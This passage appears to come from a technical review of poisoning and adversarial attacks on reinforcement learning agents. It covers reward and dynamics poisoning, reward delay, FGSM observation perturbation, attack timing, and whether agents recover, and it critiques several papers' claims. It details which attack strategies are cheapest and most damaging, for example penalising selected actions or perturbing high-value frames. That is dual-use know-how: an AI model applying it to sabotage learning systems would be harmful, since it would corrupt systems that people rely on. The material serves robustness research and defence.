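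Rakhsha and colleagues tested reward attacks and dynamics attacks on a problem with four states and two actions. When they required the target policy to beat every alternative by more than 0.85, no dynamics attack succeeded, while reward attacks still could with larger changes. They also attacked an agent as it learned. Attacks that didn't change the rewards or transitions for target actions soon made the agent follow the target policy, and the average change per step fell towards zero. Attacks designed to make the smallest overall change to the environment required more change over time, because they also altered target actions and the attacker had to intervene each time the agent took one. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), covers Q-learning agents and finds that attacks can make smaller changes if they alter rewards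 and dynamics together.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that attacks are harder when false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, like the true ones. If the target action's reward is 0, for example, the attacker cannot make any other action's immediate reward look lower.

### Which problems resist cheap attacks?

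In a table, each state-action pair has its own entry, so the attacker can lower the reward for one action without changing what the agent learns about another. An agent that generalises does not learn about each action separately. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study this case in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, using linear Markov decision processes (linear MDPs). In a linear MDP, d numbers, the features φ(s, a), describe each state-action pair, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features, φ(s, a) · θ. The probabilities of the next state are also linear in the features.

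Suppose an agent makes one decision per episode, and the true weights are θ = (0.8, 0). The target action has features (0.5, 0) and a true reward of 0.4. A rival action has features (1, 0) and a true reward of 0.8. Because the rival's features are double the target's, a linear learner will always estimate its reward as double. The attacker can report low rewards when the agent tries the rival, but every uncorrupted reward for the target action is also evidence that the rival is better. To hide this, the attacker would have to falsify the target action's rewards as well, which means corrupting rewards in nearly every episode.

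If the rival had features (0.8, 0.6) instead, its reward would be 0.64, and the attacker could use the second feature to make it look worse than the target action. False rewards based on the weights (0.8, −0.8) would leave the target action at 0.4 and lower the rival to 0.16.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this idea into a test for problems with many steps. It is a convex quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. The program looks for the false reward weights that give the target policy the largest possible margin ε, under three constraints:

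- In every state that the target policy reaches, the target action's value must exceed every other action's by at least ε.
- The target action's reward in those states must stay the same.
- The false weights at each step must have length at most √d, which is also the limit on the true weights.

If the largest margin, ε*, is above zero, the problem is attackable. The attacker can make any no-regret learner (one whose regret grows sublinearly) follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, with total reward corruption that also grows sublinearly. Each deviation adds at least ε* to the learner's regret, so if ε* = 0.1, a learner with a regret of 1,000 over a million episodes can deviate in at most 10,000 of them. The attacker needs to corrupt rewards only in those episodes.

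If ε* is zero or negative, the problem is intrinsically robust, and the total reward corruption needed to force the target policy grows at least in proportion to training time. A problem can be robust against one target policy and vulnerable to another. The proof shows this resistance for only one learner, a version of the standard algorithm LSVI-UCB with no special defence against poisoning, so other learners may still be vulnerable.

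A table is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature. For that case, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues replace the limit on the weights with a per-step limit Δ and give the margin as ε* = 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), which is positive exactly when Δ exceeds Δ₃. The non-adaptive attack on the chain achieves this margin. Zhang and colleagues note that an optimised attack by Huang and Zhu works at some levels below Δ₃, so the formula does not give the exact limit of what is possible.

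An attacker who doesn't know the environment must estimate it first. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a two-stage attack that does this. The reward corruption it needs grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes, so 10,000 times as many episodes require about 1,000 times as much corruption. The result depends on several assumptions about the learner and the data. If the attack's checks fail, the problem may still be vulnerable.

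### How well the test predicted attacks

Few realistic tasks are linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used the CTRL method to learn linear representations of four standard tasks. Half-Cheetah is a simulated two-legged robot that should run forwards, and the attacker wanted it to run backwards. In MountainCar, the attacker wanted the car to climb the wrong hill, and in Pendulum, the attacker wanted the agent to hold the pendulum sideways instead of upright. FrozenLake is a small grid in which the agent should reach a gift. CTRL produces a different representation each time it runs, so for the same task, the test classed some representations as attackable and others as robust. For each task, they attacked 100 representations of each kind, for up to 20,000 episodes.

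| Task | Predicted attackable: attacker's goal reached | Predicted robust: attacker's goal not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 98% | 93% |

The attacker's total reward corruption also grew more slowly over time in every case predicted to be attackable, and failed to slow in 92% to 100% of those predicted to be robust. The test was thus less reliable when it predicted robustness. In MountainCar, 12% of the cases predicted to be robust still ended with the behaviour the attacker wanted. The measure of slowing was also crude, because it compared the later total with a straight line fitted to the start of the run, which can reveal a slowdown but cannot establish sublinear growth.

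In a separate experiment on artificial linear problems, random errors in the reward weights left the test's result unchanged at least 98% of the time in clear cases. For problems near the boundary, with ε* between −0.1 and 0.1, accuracy fell to 60% at the highest noise level. Even small errors in the features often reversed the result. This is a serious weakness for practical use, because in most real tasks the features would have to come from a learned approximation.

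### What carries over to deep networks

The bound helps explain why deep agents might be vulnerable. They often use a γ of 0.99, at which a persistent false reward can shift a value by up to 100 times its own size. But the threshold Δ₁ is of little use for a game like Pong. While the ball is moving away from the agent's paddle, several actions may be almost equally good, so the smallest gap and Δ₁ are both close to zero. Mistakes in those states barely reduce the agent's return, but the guarantee treats them like any other mistake.

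The bound does not carry over to deep Q-networks, because its proof requires a separate table entry for each state-action pair and infinitely many visits to each pair. A deep Q-network uses the same weights for all states, and most possible screens never appear during training.

Adaptive attacks are possible against a DQN but harder to carry out. The attacker would have to track the network's weights and the contents of the replay buffer, and it could not reverse the agent's preference between actions in one visit to a state, because each update usually changes the network only slightly. Zhang and colleagues tried a small version on a DQN that had already learned to balance a pole on a cart for the full 200 steps of an episode. A simple attacker subtracted 1.1 from every reward, which turned the usual +1 per step into −0.1 and rewarded the agent for dropping the pole early. An adaptive attacker,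 trained by deep reinforcement learning, ruined the agent's performance much faster. But the researchers froze every layer of the network except the last to make the attacker's task manageable. The attacker was also trying to cause general damage, so the test doesn't show that it could have forced a target policy.

With its other layers frozen, that DQN was close to a linear learner with fixed features. The result on intrinsic robustness also depends on fixed features, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that it may not hold for the original, non-linear task. Their experiments classified the same task as both robust and vulnerable, depending on which representation CTRL had learned. In an ordinary DQN, the features change throughout training, partly in response to poisoned rewards. The agent may then no longer be able to learn from uncorrupted rewards for the target action that another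 action is better.

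## Are intermittent attacks as damaging as continuous ones?

The damage from an attack depends mostly on which steps the attacker corrupts. An attacker who waits for particular actions can ruin an agent by corrupting about one step in a hundred, while one who picks steps at random often achieves little, even with large changes. A continuous attack can fail completely if it changes every reward by the same amount. The action gap and the discount factor determine how large false rewards must be to change a policy, but not how many steps an attacker must corrupt.

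### An example with two actions

Suppose an agent is always in the same state and has two actions. The better action gives a reward of 1 and the worse one 0.5. The agent averages the rewards it receives for each action and prefers the action with the higher average. The table shows the long-run averages under three attacks, each with attack probability p.

| Attack | Better action | Worse action | Order reverses |
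|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant Δ to any reward | 1 + pΔ | 0.5 + pΔ | Never |
| Flip the sign of any reward | 1 − 2p | 0.5(1 − 2p) | Above p = 0.5 |
| Flip the sign of the better action's rewards only | 1 − 2p | 0.5 | Above p = 0.25 |

If two actions have average rewards of 1 and 0.5, an attacker who adds a constant Δ at every step leaves the better action 0.5 ahead, so a continuous attack of this kind does no more harm than an intermittent one. Flipping the sign of each reward with probability p multiplies both averages by the same factor, 1 − 2p. At p = 0.4 the averages are 0.2 and 0.1, so the agent still prefers the better action but needs more experience to tell the two apart. Above p = 0.5 both averages are negative and the worse action has the higher one, so flipping every reward succeeds where flipping 40% of them fails. An attacker who flips only the better action's rewards needs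 half that rate, and succeeds once p exceeds 0.25.

This attacker can act even less often once the agent has switched to the worse action. With an exploration rate of ε = 0.1, the agent tries the better action on only 5% of steps, and the attacker needs to act only on those steps. These infrequent attacks can still falsify every reward that would have shown the agent its mistake.

Several corrupted rewards in a row are especially harmful to an agent that gives more weight to recent experience. With a learning rate of 0.1, flipping three consecutive rewards from 1 to −1 lowers the better action's estimate from 1 to 0.8, 0.62 and then 0.458, just below the worse action's 0.5. A single true reward would raise it back to 0.512, so the attacker has to keep flipping rewards.

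*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) analyses attacks on bandits, which are problems with only one state. The attacker lowers the reward of every action except a chosen target. The agent then takes the target action on all but a vanishing share of steps, while the total corruption grows only with the logarithm of training time, so going from 10,000 steps to 100 million would roughly double it. As in the attacks by Rakhsha and colleagues, the total corruption stays low only if the agent explores less and less. If ε stayed at 0.1, the attacker would have to keep corrupting a fixed share of steps.

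### Why random timing often fails

Tasks with many states give random attacks one more way to work, because a policy can affect how long an episode lasts. Xu and colleagues study an attacker who adds a fixed amount Δ to the reward at random steps, whatever the agent is doing. If L is the average length of an episode under some policy, the policy's expected return (without discounting) becomes

return under attack = true return + p × Δ × L

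The attack thus acts as a bonus or penalty for every step the episode lasts. Xu and colleagues prove that it is "trivial" in two situations, meaning that an efficient learner still finds a near-optimal policy. In the first, all policies produce episodes of the same length, so the attack changes their total rewards equally. In the second, the attack favours policies that were already better, for example by adding a bonus in a task where better policies produce longer episodes.

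In CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the random attack can reverse the best policy only if it penalizes the agent often enough. The agent earns 1 for each step the pole stays up, so random bonuses only make balancing more attractive. Subtracting 5 from the reward on a random fraction p of steps lowers the average reward per step to 1 − 5p. If the attacker corrupts 2% of steps, the average is 0.9 and balancing is still the best policy. Above p = 0.2, the average is negative and the agent does best by dropping the pole at once.

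Random timing also weakens large changes. Adding 25 to a random 1% of rewards raises the average reward by only 0.25, the same as adding 0.25 to every reward. A random attacker has to corrupt every step to shift an action's average reward by the full amount B, but an attacker who watches the agent's actions can do it by corrupting only the steps on which the agent takes that action.

### Penalising selected actions

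Xu and colleagues use this idea in two black-box attacks. In the action-evasion attack, the attacker generates a random policy and subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent takes the action this policy would choose. The agent learns to avoid one action in each state. If actions are continuous, such as the forces applied to a robot's joints, the attacker penalises all actions within a set distance of the random policy's action.

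The attacker doesn't know which actions are good, but in some tasks it only has to block one of them. For example, a maze might have ten junctions, with only one of the four directions at each leading towards the exit. An attacker that rules out a random direction at each junction has a 94% chance of blocking at least one correct turn (1 − 0.75¹⁰). In an open space, however, the agent can still reach the exit by a slightly longer route.

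The action-inducing attack is meant for such cases. The attacker again generates a random policy, but penalises every action that differs from it. The agent learns to follow this policy, which will rarely lead it to an exit even in an open space.

Both attacks are cheap because the attacker leaves alone the actions that the agent eventually prefers. For tasks with discrete actions, Xu and colleagues give the bound

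C ≤ [ (1 − q)δ + q ] × T

where T is the number of training steps, δ is the share of steps on which an efficient learner departs from the policy that looks best, and q is the chance that it fails to learn efficiently. With δ = 0.02 and q = 0.01, the attacker corrupts at most about 3% of steps. The two attacks can still differ in cost. An ε-greedy agent with four actions and ε = 0.1 tries any one inferior action on 2.5% of steps, and all three inferior actions on 7.5%. Once such an agent has settled down, the action-inducing attack would therefore require about three times as many corrupted steps as action evasion.

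The bound holds only if the penalty is large enough to outweigh the benefit of the penalised action. Otherwise the agent keeps taking that action and the attacker has to keep applying the penalty, much as in the tabular problems where Zhang and colleagues derived their thresholds. When Xu and colleagues removed the limits on the number of corrupted steps, small penalties did little damage. Larger penalties did more, until further increases made little difference.

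### Results on eight tasks

Xu and colleagues compared the three attacks on eight simulated tasks. They trained two methods on four tasks with discrete actions (CartPole, LunarLander, MountainCar and Acrobot): dueling DQN, which estimates the value of a state separately from how its actions compare, and a version combined with double DQN. On four robot-movement tasks with continuous actions (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer), they used PPO and three methods that learn from a replay buffer (DDPG, TD3 and SAC). They describe attack budgets between 0.5% and 20% of training steps, and the attacker had to stop when its budget ran out. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the scores of the best policy the agent reached at any point in each run.

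The corrupted rewards were few but large. The maximum change per step was about three to seven times the difference in average reward per step between the best and worst policies. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop forwards, the maximum change was 25 and the difference was 4. Xu and colleagues also meant to keep the total change in each episode below the difference in return between the best and worst policies. Their settings exceed that limit in two tasks, allowing a total change of 200 in MountainCar, where the limit is 100, and 500 in Acrobot, where it is 400.

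The next table gives the Hopper scores for two learners. Without an attack, SAC reached 3,496 and TD3 reached 3,502.

| Learner and attack | 0.1% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, random time | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3, random time | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
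| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

With a budget of 1% of steps (6,000 of 600,000), the random attack lowered TD3's score by less than 1%, while action evasion lowered it by 95%. At 0.1%, no attack did much damage. The damage rose abruptly between these budgets, as it would if the attacker had to keep penalizing an action until the agent stopped choosing it. The action-inducing attack did less damage to both learners at 2% than at 1%. This may be chance, because scores often varied widely between runs at those budgets.

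Across the other tasks, agents under the random attack usually performed about as well as agents under no attack. The two selective attacks usually did much more damage. Action evasion was the stronger of the two against DDPG in HalfCheetah, while the action-inducing attack was stronger against dueling DQN in MountainCar. In MountainCar, agents rarely took a penalised action after the first few rounds of training, as the theory predicts.

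The selective attacks failed against dueling DQN in LunarLander, where the agent must land a spacecraft. Xu and colleagues suggest that their assumption that the agent learns efficiently may not hold in that case. An agent that kept trying penalised actions would use up the attacker's budget before learning to avoid them.

They also tested an attacker who flips the sign of every reward. If the attacker could do this throughout training, the worst policy would look best. With a budget of 1% of steps, though, it did about as little damage as the random attack:

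| Task and learner | No attack | Random time | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,502 | 3,482 | 3,157 |
| Hopper, SAC | 3,496 | 3,355 | 3,521 |
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 9,341 | 6,622 | 7,463 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,610 | 7,694 | 7,603 |

This is a weak test of sign flipping. An attacker who flips every reward from the start, with no other limit, would use up a 1% budget in the first 1% of training, when the agent has hardly learned anything. The result shows that this is a poor way to use a small budget, but it is little evidence about sign flips at well-chosen moments.

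The HalfCheetah results also show a limit of the theory about random attacks. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so adding a constant to the reward at random steps cannot change which policy is best, which makes the attack "trivial" for an ideal learner. Yet it lowered the best score by 29% for DDPG and 20% for TD3. A plausible reason is that occasional reward changes of up to 42, in a task where good policies earn about 12 per step, make the value estimates too noisy for the network to learn well in the time available.

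### One false reward per episode

In tasks where the agent receives a reward only at the end, an attacker can do great damage by corrupting one step per episode. Majadas, García and Fernández tested this in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021) on 50 random 20 × 20 grids. The agent started 20 to 25 steps from several goals worth 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and all other squares gave 0. It learned with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the value of the action the agent takes next rather than the best available one. Whenever the agent reached a goal, the attacker flipped the sign of the reward with probability p.

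In most experiments the attacker waited until episode 1,000, when the agent already knew a route to a goal. At p = 0.3, performance fell sharply within a few episodes. Agents that used ε-greedy exploration with a low ε then partly recovered while the attack continued. Agents that used softmax exploration, which picks actions with higher estimated values more often, did not improve. Above p = 0.4, all the learned policies failed.

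Random sign flips could reverse these agents' preferences even below p = 0.5, where the average goal reward is still positive and the two-action example suggests no reversal. The agents reacted strongly to recent rewards. At their learning rate of 0.125, six flips in a row turn an estimate of 1 negative. An agent that expects a penalty at a goal avoids it, so it rarely collects the true rewards that could correct its estimate.

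Agents that explored widely at first did better. Majadas and colleagues lowered ε steadily from 1 to 0 over 5,000 episodes and attacked from the beginning. Below p = 0.3, these agents ended up almost as good as agents under no attack. At p = 0.3 and 0.4, their policies got worse as exploration declined. From p = 0.5 upwards, a threshold that matches the simple calculation, the agents were lost in every episode.

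Majadas and colleagues also counted how many false rewards the attacker used to destroy a policy. At p = 0.3 it used more than 1,000 against the agents that explored most. At p = 0.7 it used fewer than 400 against agents that still followed a learned policy. Attacking in every episode (p = 1) took the fewest, about half as many as p = 0.7. The first two figures exaggerate the difference because they are for different groups of agents. Six flips in a row are certain at p = 1 if the agent keeps returning to the goal, but they have only a 12% chance at p = 0.7 and a 0.07% chance at p = 0.3. A less frequent attack therefore lets the agent keep reaching the goal, so the attacker has to keep corrupting its rewards.

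Even at p = 1, when the attack targeted every episode, it corrupted at most one step per episode, on a route of 20 steps or more. The attack was therefore intermittent when measured in steps, and continuous only in that it left no true goal rewards.

### True rewards at the wrong time

An attacker can also do serious damage without changing the value of any reward. *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who has taken over the software that schedules a robot's computations. For instance, a self-driving car might calculate its reward from camera images that show its position in the lane. The attacker can delay that calculation, so the agent pairs the reward with a later state and action.

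Sarkar and colleagues tested a double DQN with a dueling network on Pong and Breakout, delaying rewards by up to eight steps. The agent's score stayed close to −21 in Pong, the worst possible result, and close to 0 in Breakout. For general damage, delaying every reward by eight steps or releasing stored rewards in random order worked about as well as a strategy the attacker had trained with deep reinforcement learning. Doubling the maximum delay to 16 steps added very little. The attacks also ruined networks that had already learned to play well.

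One defence is to give each reward a secure time stamp and reject any that arrive out of order. The attacker can then only shift rewards to later steps or drop some. This defence hardly helped in Pong, where the score under attack was still about −20. In Breakout, the score stayed far below normal.

These attackers could interfere at any step, but in Pong they may have changed few rewards, because most steps give a reward of 0. If the agent loses a game 21–0 and each lost point arrives eight steps late, each delay changes the reward at two steps, the one where the agent lost the point and the one eight steps later. That is at most 42 changes in a game that typically lasts around a thousand steps. These changes matter because they affect the only informative rewards. The next rally has usually begun by the time a delayed reward arrives, so the screen shows little of how the agent won or lost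 the point.

An attacker can stop an agent from learning by scrambling its rewards, but has to time them deliberately to teach it a specific behaviour. Sarkar and colleagues tried to teach the agent to stay still in states where a well-trained agent would move, and their planned attacks achieved this clearly more often than random reordering did.

### Choosing when to disturb observations

The most cited comparison of timing for observation perturbation is *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017), which used FGSM with ε = 0.001 to perturb the frames of an A3C agent playing Pong. Perturbing every tenth frame had little effect. Perturbing only the frames where the agent estimated the state's value at above 1.4, a sign that it might be about to score, did far more damage. This second attack perturbed about as many frames per episode as the first, 120 compared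 with 125.

In another version, the attacker computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between. This worked as well as computing one for each frame and took less computation, but it is still a contiguous attack because it corrupts every frame.

Later papers disagree about whether these were attacks on training. Behzadan and Munir say they were, both in their second 2017 paper and in their 2018 survey. In the 2017 paper, they also attribute to Kos and Song an attack that perturbs each observation with probability p. Majadas and colleagues also treat them as training-time attacks, but Zhang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Sarkar and colleagues list them among attacks on trained agents.

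The original paper supports the second reading. Kos and Song first trained the agent until it played optimally, and they describe their basic attack as an evaluation of that trained agent. For the timing tests, they chose frames at fixed intervals or by estimated value, not at random with probability p. They let the agent learn from perturbed frames only in a separate re-training experiment, where they perturbed every frame. Their result is therefore best read as showing which moments matter to a trained agent, not as evidence that an intermittent attack can do lasting damage to what an agent learns.

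Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a similar pattern in trained agents. Their attacker perturbed a frame only when the agent strongly preferred its best action to its worst. In Pong, this happens when the ball is about to reach the paddle; when the ball is far away, the choice of action hardly matters. Across five Atari games, this attack reduced the score as much as perturbing every frame, using a quarter as many perturbations.

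The same rule might not work as well during training, because an agent that has learned little has few strong preferences to exploit. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* directly tests timing during training. Its attack, VA2C-P, chooses which policy updates to poison. Before each update, the attacker computes the best poison it can find within its limits, then estimates how far the resulting policy would differ from the one the agent would learn from clean data. It poisons the update only if this difference is large compared with those for earlier updates. For example, with 20 poisonings left and 100 updates to go, it poisons the update if the difference is in the top 20% so far.

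The experiments covered five tasks and four policy-gradient methods, including PPO and A2C, a close relative of A3C. They compared VA2C-P with an attacker who computed the poison in the same way but applied it to randomly chosen updates. VA2C-P reduced the agent's reward more in almost every case. Since the two attackers differed only in when they attacked, this is good evidence that timing matters during training. An attacker who chose both the updates and the changes to the rewards at random often did little harm, and in some cases the agent earned more reward than without an attack.

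## Do agents recover while an intermittent attack continues?

Some agents recover while the attack continues. Deep Q-networks that had already learned Breakout and Pong regained their scores while an attacker perturbed 20% or 40% of their observations, but not when the attacker perturbed 80% or all of them. A later paper put the limit for recovery at half of observations, but the evidence for that figure is weak. Neither paper tested a rate between 40% and 80%, the argument for the figure has a gap, and an agent trained with another method learned to play well again while every frame was perturbed.

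### The Breakout and Pong experiments

Behzadan and Munir published the main experiment in 2017. They trained DQNs on the two games until the average score was at or near its peak. The attack then ran for the rest of training. The attacker perturbed each observation with probability p, which was 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.0 in different runs. They studied partial attacks because a real attacker probably couldn't alter every observation.

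The attacker used FGSM with a limit of 0.004 per pixel and tried to make the network choose any action except the one it rated best. The attacker could read the network's weights at every step, so it computed each perturbation from the current weights. The agent therefore could not recover by memorising a fixed set of false frames.

At p = 0.2 and 0.4, the score fell fairly steadily to a minimum and then climbed back towards its earlier level. At p = 0.8 and 1.0, it fell and had not recovered by the end of the experiment. The pattern was the same in both games, and the Pong runs covered more training.

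The curves show the average score over the last 100 episodes. If an agent's Pong score dropped suddenly and stayed low, this average would take 100 games, or roughly 100,000 steps, to reach the new level. The curves therefore cannot show whether the agents got worse gradually or suddenly, and the real low point came earlier than the plotted one. The paper also reports no repeat runs, although DQN scores often vary a good deal from run to run.

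### What the attacked agents had learned

Behzadan and Munir tested the agents on clean frames after training to separate lasting damage from the immediate effect of perturbed frames. Agents trained at p = 0.2 and 0.4 played almost as well as unattacked agents. Agents trained at p = 0.8 and 1.0 played badly even on clean frames, so the attack had damaged their policies.

They then tested the agents with FGSM on every frame, at the same strength as in training. Agents that had trained under attack scored higher than agents that had not. An agent could recover at p = 0.2 without learning anything about perturbed frames, by playing well enough on the other 80% to make up for its mistakes. Kos and Song's trained Pong agent did something like this when they perturbed every tenth frame. But this test had no clean frames, so the higher score shows that the agents had learned to respond correctly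 to some perturbed frames.

The gain was limited, however. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) reported that the score in Pong rose from −21 to −5, where the best possible score is +21. (This is not the Zhang group that studied reward poisoning.) An agent that scores −5 still loses, for example by 21 points to 16. Agents that recovered at 20% or 40% still did not play well when every frame was false.

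### Exploring with noisy weights

Behzadan and Munir ran every test with two methods of exploration, ε-greedy and NoisyNet. With NoisyNet, a method from *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (2017), the agent always takes the action it rates highest, but the ratings themselves vary. Each weight in the network's final layers becomes

w = μ + σξ

where ξ is a random number with an average of zero. Training adjusts both μ, the weight's average value, and σ, the amount of noise. A weight with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1 might be 0.42 on one draw and 0.57 on the next, and the agent's preferred action may change with it. If training shrinks σ, the agent explores less.

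Drawing a separate random number for every weight is slow, so the DQN version draws one for each input and one for each output of a layer and combines them. A layer with 3,136 inputs and 512 outputs then needs 3,648 random numbers instead of about 1.6 million.

At p = 0.2 and 0.4, the ε-greedy agents' scores fell less than the NoisyNet agents' scores, but the NoisyNet agents began to recover sooner. Behzadan and Munir took this to mean that ε-greedy agents are more robust and NoisyNet agents more resilient. The ε-greedy agents also scored higher in every test with a contiguous attack. Behzadan and Munir suggest that because these agents took longer to begin recovering, they met more perturbed frames and so learned to handle a wider variety. However, the number of perturbed frames an agent meets depends on p and the length of training, not on when its score starts to rise. If two agents train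 equally long at the same p, the difference would have to lie in the kinds of frames they meet.

A year later, the same researchers found the opposite ranking. In *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) compared NoisyNet and ε-greedy agents on three Atari games, using perturbations of almost the same size, 1/255. The NoisyNet agents lost less performance in all three games, whether the attack came during training or afterwards. In Assault, the training-time attack hardly affected them.

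The second study's training-time attack was the policy induction attack, in which the attacker computes perturbations on a replica of the victim. Noise in the victim's weights may make these perturbations transfer less well, but that doesn't help when the attacker can read the weights directly, as in the 2017 study. However, NoisyNet also did better in the 2018 study against white-box attacks on finished agents, and on this the two studies disagree. They used different games, and most of the agents tested in 2017 had trained under attack, while those tested in 2018 had not. Together, the two papers give no good reason to prefer either method.

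### Does the replay buffer explain the fall and the recovery?

Behzadan and Munir attribute the turning point to the amount of perturbed experience the agent has collected. Soon after the attack begins, perturbed observations are too rare in the batches from the replay buffer for the agent to learn how to deal with them. Once there are enough, it starts to adapt.

The table shows what this would mean for each attack probability. The second column gives the share of transitions in which both observations are clean, once new experience has replaced everything in the buffer. The third gives the time needed to collect 10,000 perturbed observations, a number chosen only for illustration.

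| p | Fully clean transitions | Steps to collect 10,000 perturbed observations | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | 50,000 | Recovered |
| 0.4 | 36% | 25,000 | Recovered |
| 0.8 | 4% | 12,500 | Did not recover in the run |
| 1.0 | 0% | 10,000 | Did not recover in the run |

The failures at high p are more likely due to a shortage of clean experience. At p = 0.4, over a third of the transitions still correctly show the agent where its actions lead, but at p = 0.8 hardly any do. The need for a critical mass of perturbed experience can explain a delay before recovery, but not these failures. If that were all an agent needed, the agents at p = 1.0 would have recovered first.

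Recovery also does not require a replay buffer, because Kos and Song saw an A3C agent recover, and A3C agents have no buffer. For DQNs, one could test the buffer's role directly by keeping p fixed and changing the buffer's size. With a buffer twice as large, the perturbed share of each batch grows half as fast, so the turning point should come later.

### The case for a limit at one half

In *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) repeated the experiment on CartPole with the same four attack probabilities, again starting the attack after the agent had mastered the task. The agent recovered rather quickly at p = 0.2 and 0.4, but did not recover within the run at p = 0.8 and 1.0.

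In the runs at high p, the score peaked early in the attack, then dropped for good about 50,000 steps after the attack began. The buffer held 50,000 transitions, so the last experience from before the attack left it at about that point. Behzadan and Hsu conclude that this leftover clean experience had been keeping the score up, which fits the idea that these agents lacked clean experience.

They also offer a mathematical argument for a limit at p = 0.5. It assumes an attacker whose perturbations always succeed in changing the agent's action, and it runs as follows:

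1. After the attack begins, the buffer holds both clean and perturbed experiences. Let n(s) be the probability that an update draws a clean experience starting in state s, and a(s) the probability that it draws a perturbed one.
2. The expected error that the agent tries to reduce for state s is then a(s) [r̃ + γV(s̃′)] + n(s) [r + γV(s′)] − V(s), where V is the value of a state, s̃′ is the false next state and r̃ is the reward that goes with it. The first term biases the result.
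3. For the influence of this bias to shrink as training goes on, n(s) must be larger at each update than at the one before.
4. If the agent samples its buffer uniformly and the attacker does not care which wrong action it causes, this condition "reduces to" n(s) > p for every state, which Behzadan and Hsu interpret as p < 0.5.

The fourth step does not follow from the third, because the third compares the clean share with its value a moment earlier, while the fourth compares it with the attack probability. The share can be rising or falling whether it is large or small.

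Apart from random fluctuations, an attack with constant p never meets the condition in the third step. Suppose the buffer holds N clean transitions when the attack begins, and count an experience as clean if its starting observation is clean. After t steps the clean share is 1 − pt/N, until it reaches 1 − p at t = N and stays there. With p = 0.2 and N = 50,000, the share falls from 100% to 90% after 25,000 steps and to 80% after 50,000, and it never rises. The condition would therefore rule out recovery at p = 0.2, but the agent did recover at that rate.

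The figure of one half appears only when the settled share, 1 − p, is substituted into the condition from the fourth step, which gives 1 − p > p, or p < 0.5. Under this rule, the agent recovers if it has more clean experience than perturbed experience. But n(s) is defined as the chance of drawing one particular state from the whole buffer. These chances add up to at most 1 over all states, so at most four states could have a chance above 0.2. The rule makes sense only if n(s) instead means the clean share of the experiences that start in s.

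Even as a rule of thumb, the majority rule depends on what counts as a clean transition. If both observations in a transition must be clean, clean transitions are the majority only when p is below about 0.29, yet the agents at p = 0.4 recovered.

There is also no obvious reason to expect a sudden change once half the targets are corrupted. If a share p of an action's targets use a false next state whose estimated value is D lower than the true one's, the average target drops by γpD. This drop grows smoothly with p, and the action gap determines whether it changes which action the agent prefers. For example, if D is 2, γ is 0.99 and the attack affects only the better of two actions, an agent with a gap of 0.5 would switch to the worse action once p exceeded about 0.25. With a gap of 1.5, it would switch only above about 0.76.

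The assumption that the attacker always succeeds is also a problem, because it rules out the most natural way to recover, which is to learn the right action on perturbed frames. Without such learning, an agent at p = 0.4 would take a wrong action on 40% of steps however long it trained. Recovery depends on how often perturbations work, and real FGSM perturbations sometimes fail. At p = 0.8 with a success rate of 60%, the agent would choose wrongly on 48% of steps, just under the supposed limit. Behzadan and Hsu acknowledge that their theoretical attacker differs from a real one in this respect, and that training on perturbed frames makes an agent more resistant to the same kind of perturbation.

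The argument also assumes that the agent samples uniformly from its buffer, but the paper lists prioritised replay among its CartPole agent's settings, and prioritised replay favours transitions with large errors. Perturbed transitions probably have larger errors than clean ones, at least at first. If the agent in these runs used those settings, perturbed experience made up a larger share of each batch than p.

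The only remaining evidence is the experiments, which fit any limit between 0.4 and 0.8 equally well. The CartPole runs show the same pattern outside Atari games, but they used the same four values of p, so they don't narrow the range.

Behzadan and Hsu also argue that perturbing every state with equal probability is an inefficient way to make an agent robust, since mistakes matter far more in some states than others. In their alternative, adversarially guided exploration, the agent sees true observations but explores its worst actions more often than mediocre ones. This preference grows as the exploration rate ε falls. With two actions whose values differ by 1, the method gives the worse action a weight of 73% at ε = 1 and 99% at ε = 0.2. The agent thus practices escaping the situations its worst mistakes lead to.

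In a test of this result, a second agent learned to attack the first by forcing it into bad actions. The attacker did less damage to an agent trained with guided exploration than to one trained with ε-greedy exploration, even though it used more perturbations. The test measures how well an agent copes with wrong actions, whatever their cause, but not whether it would interpret a perturbed frame correctly.

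### Is there a phase transition?

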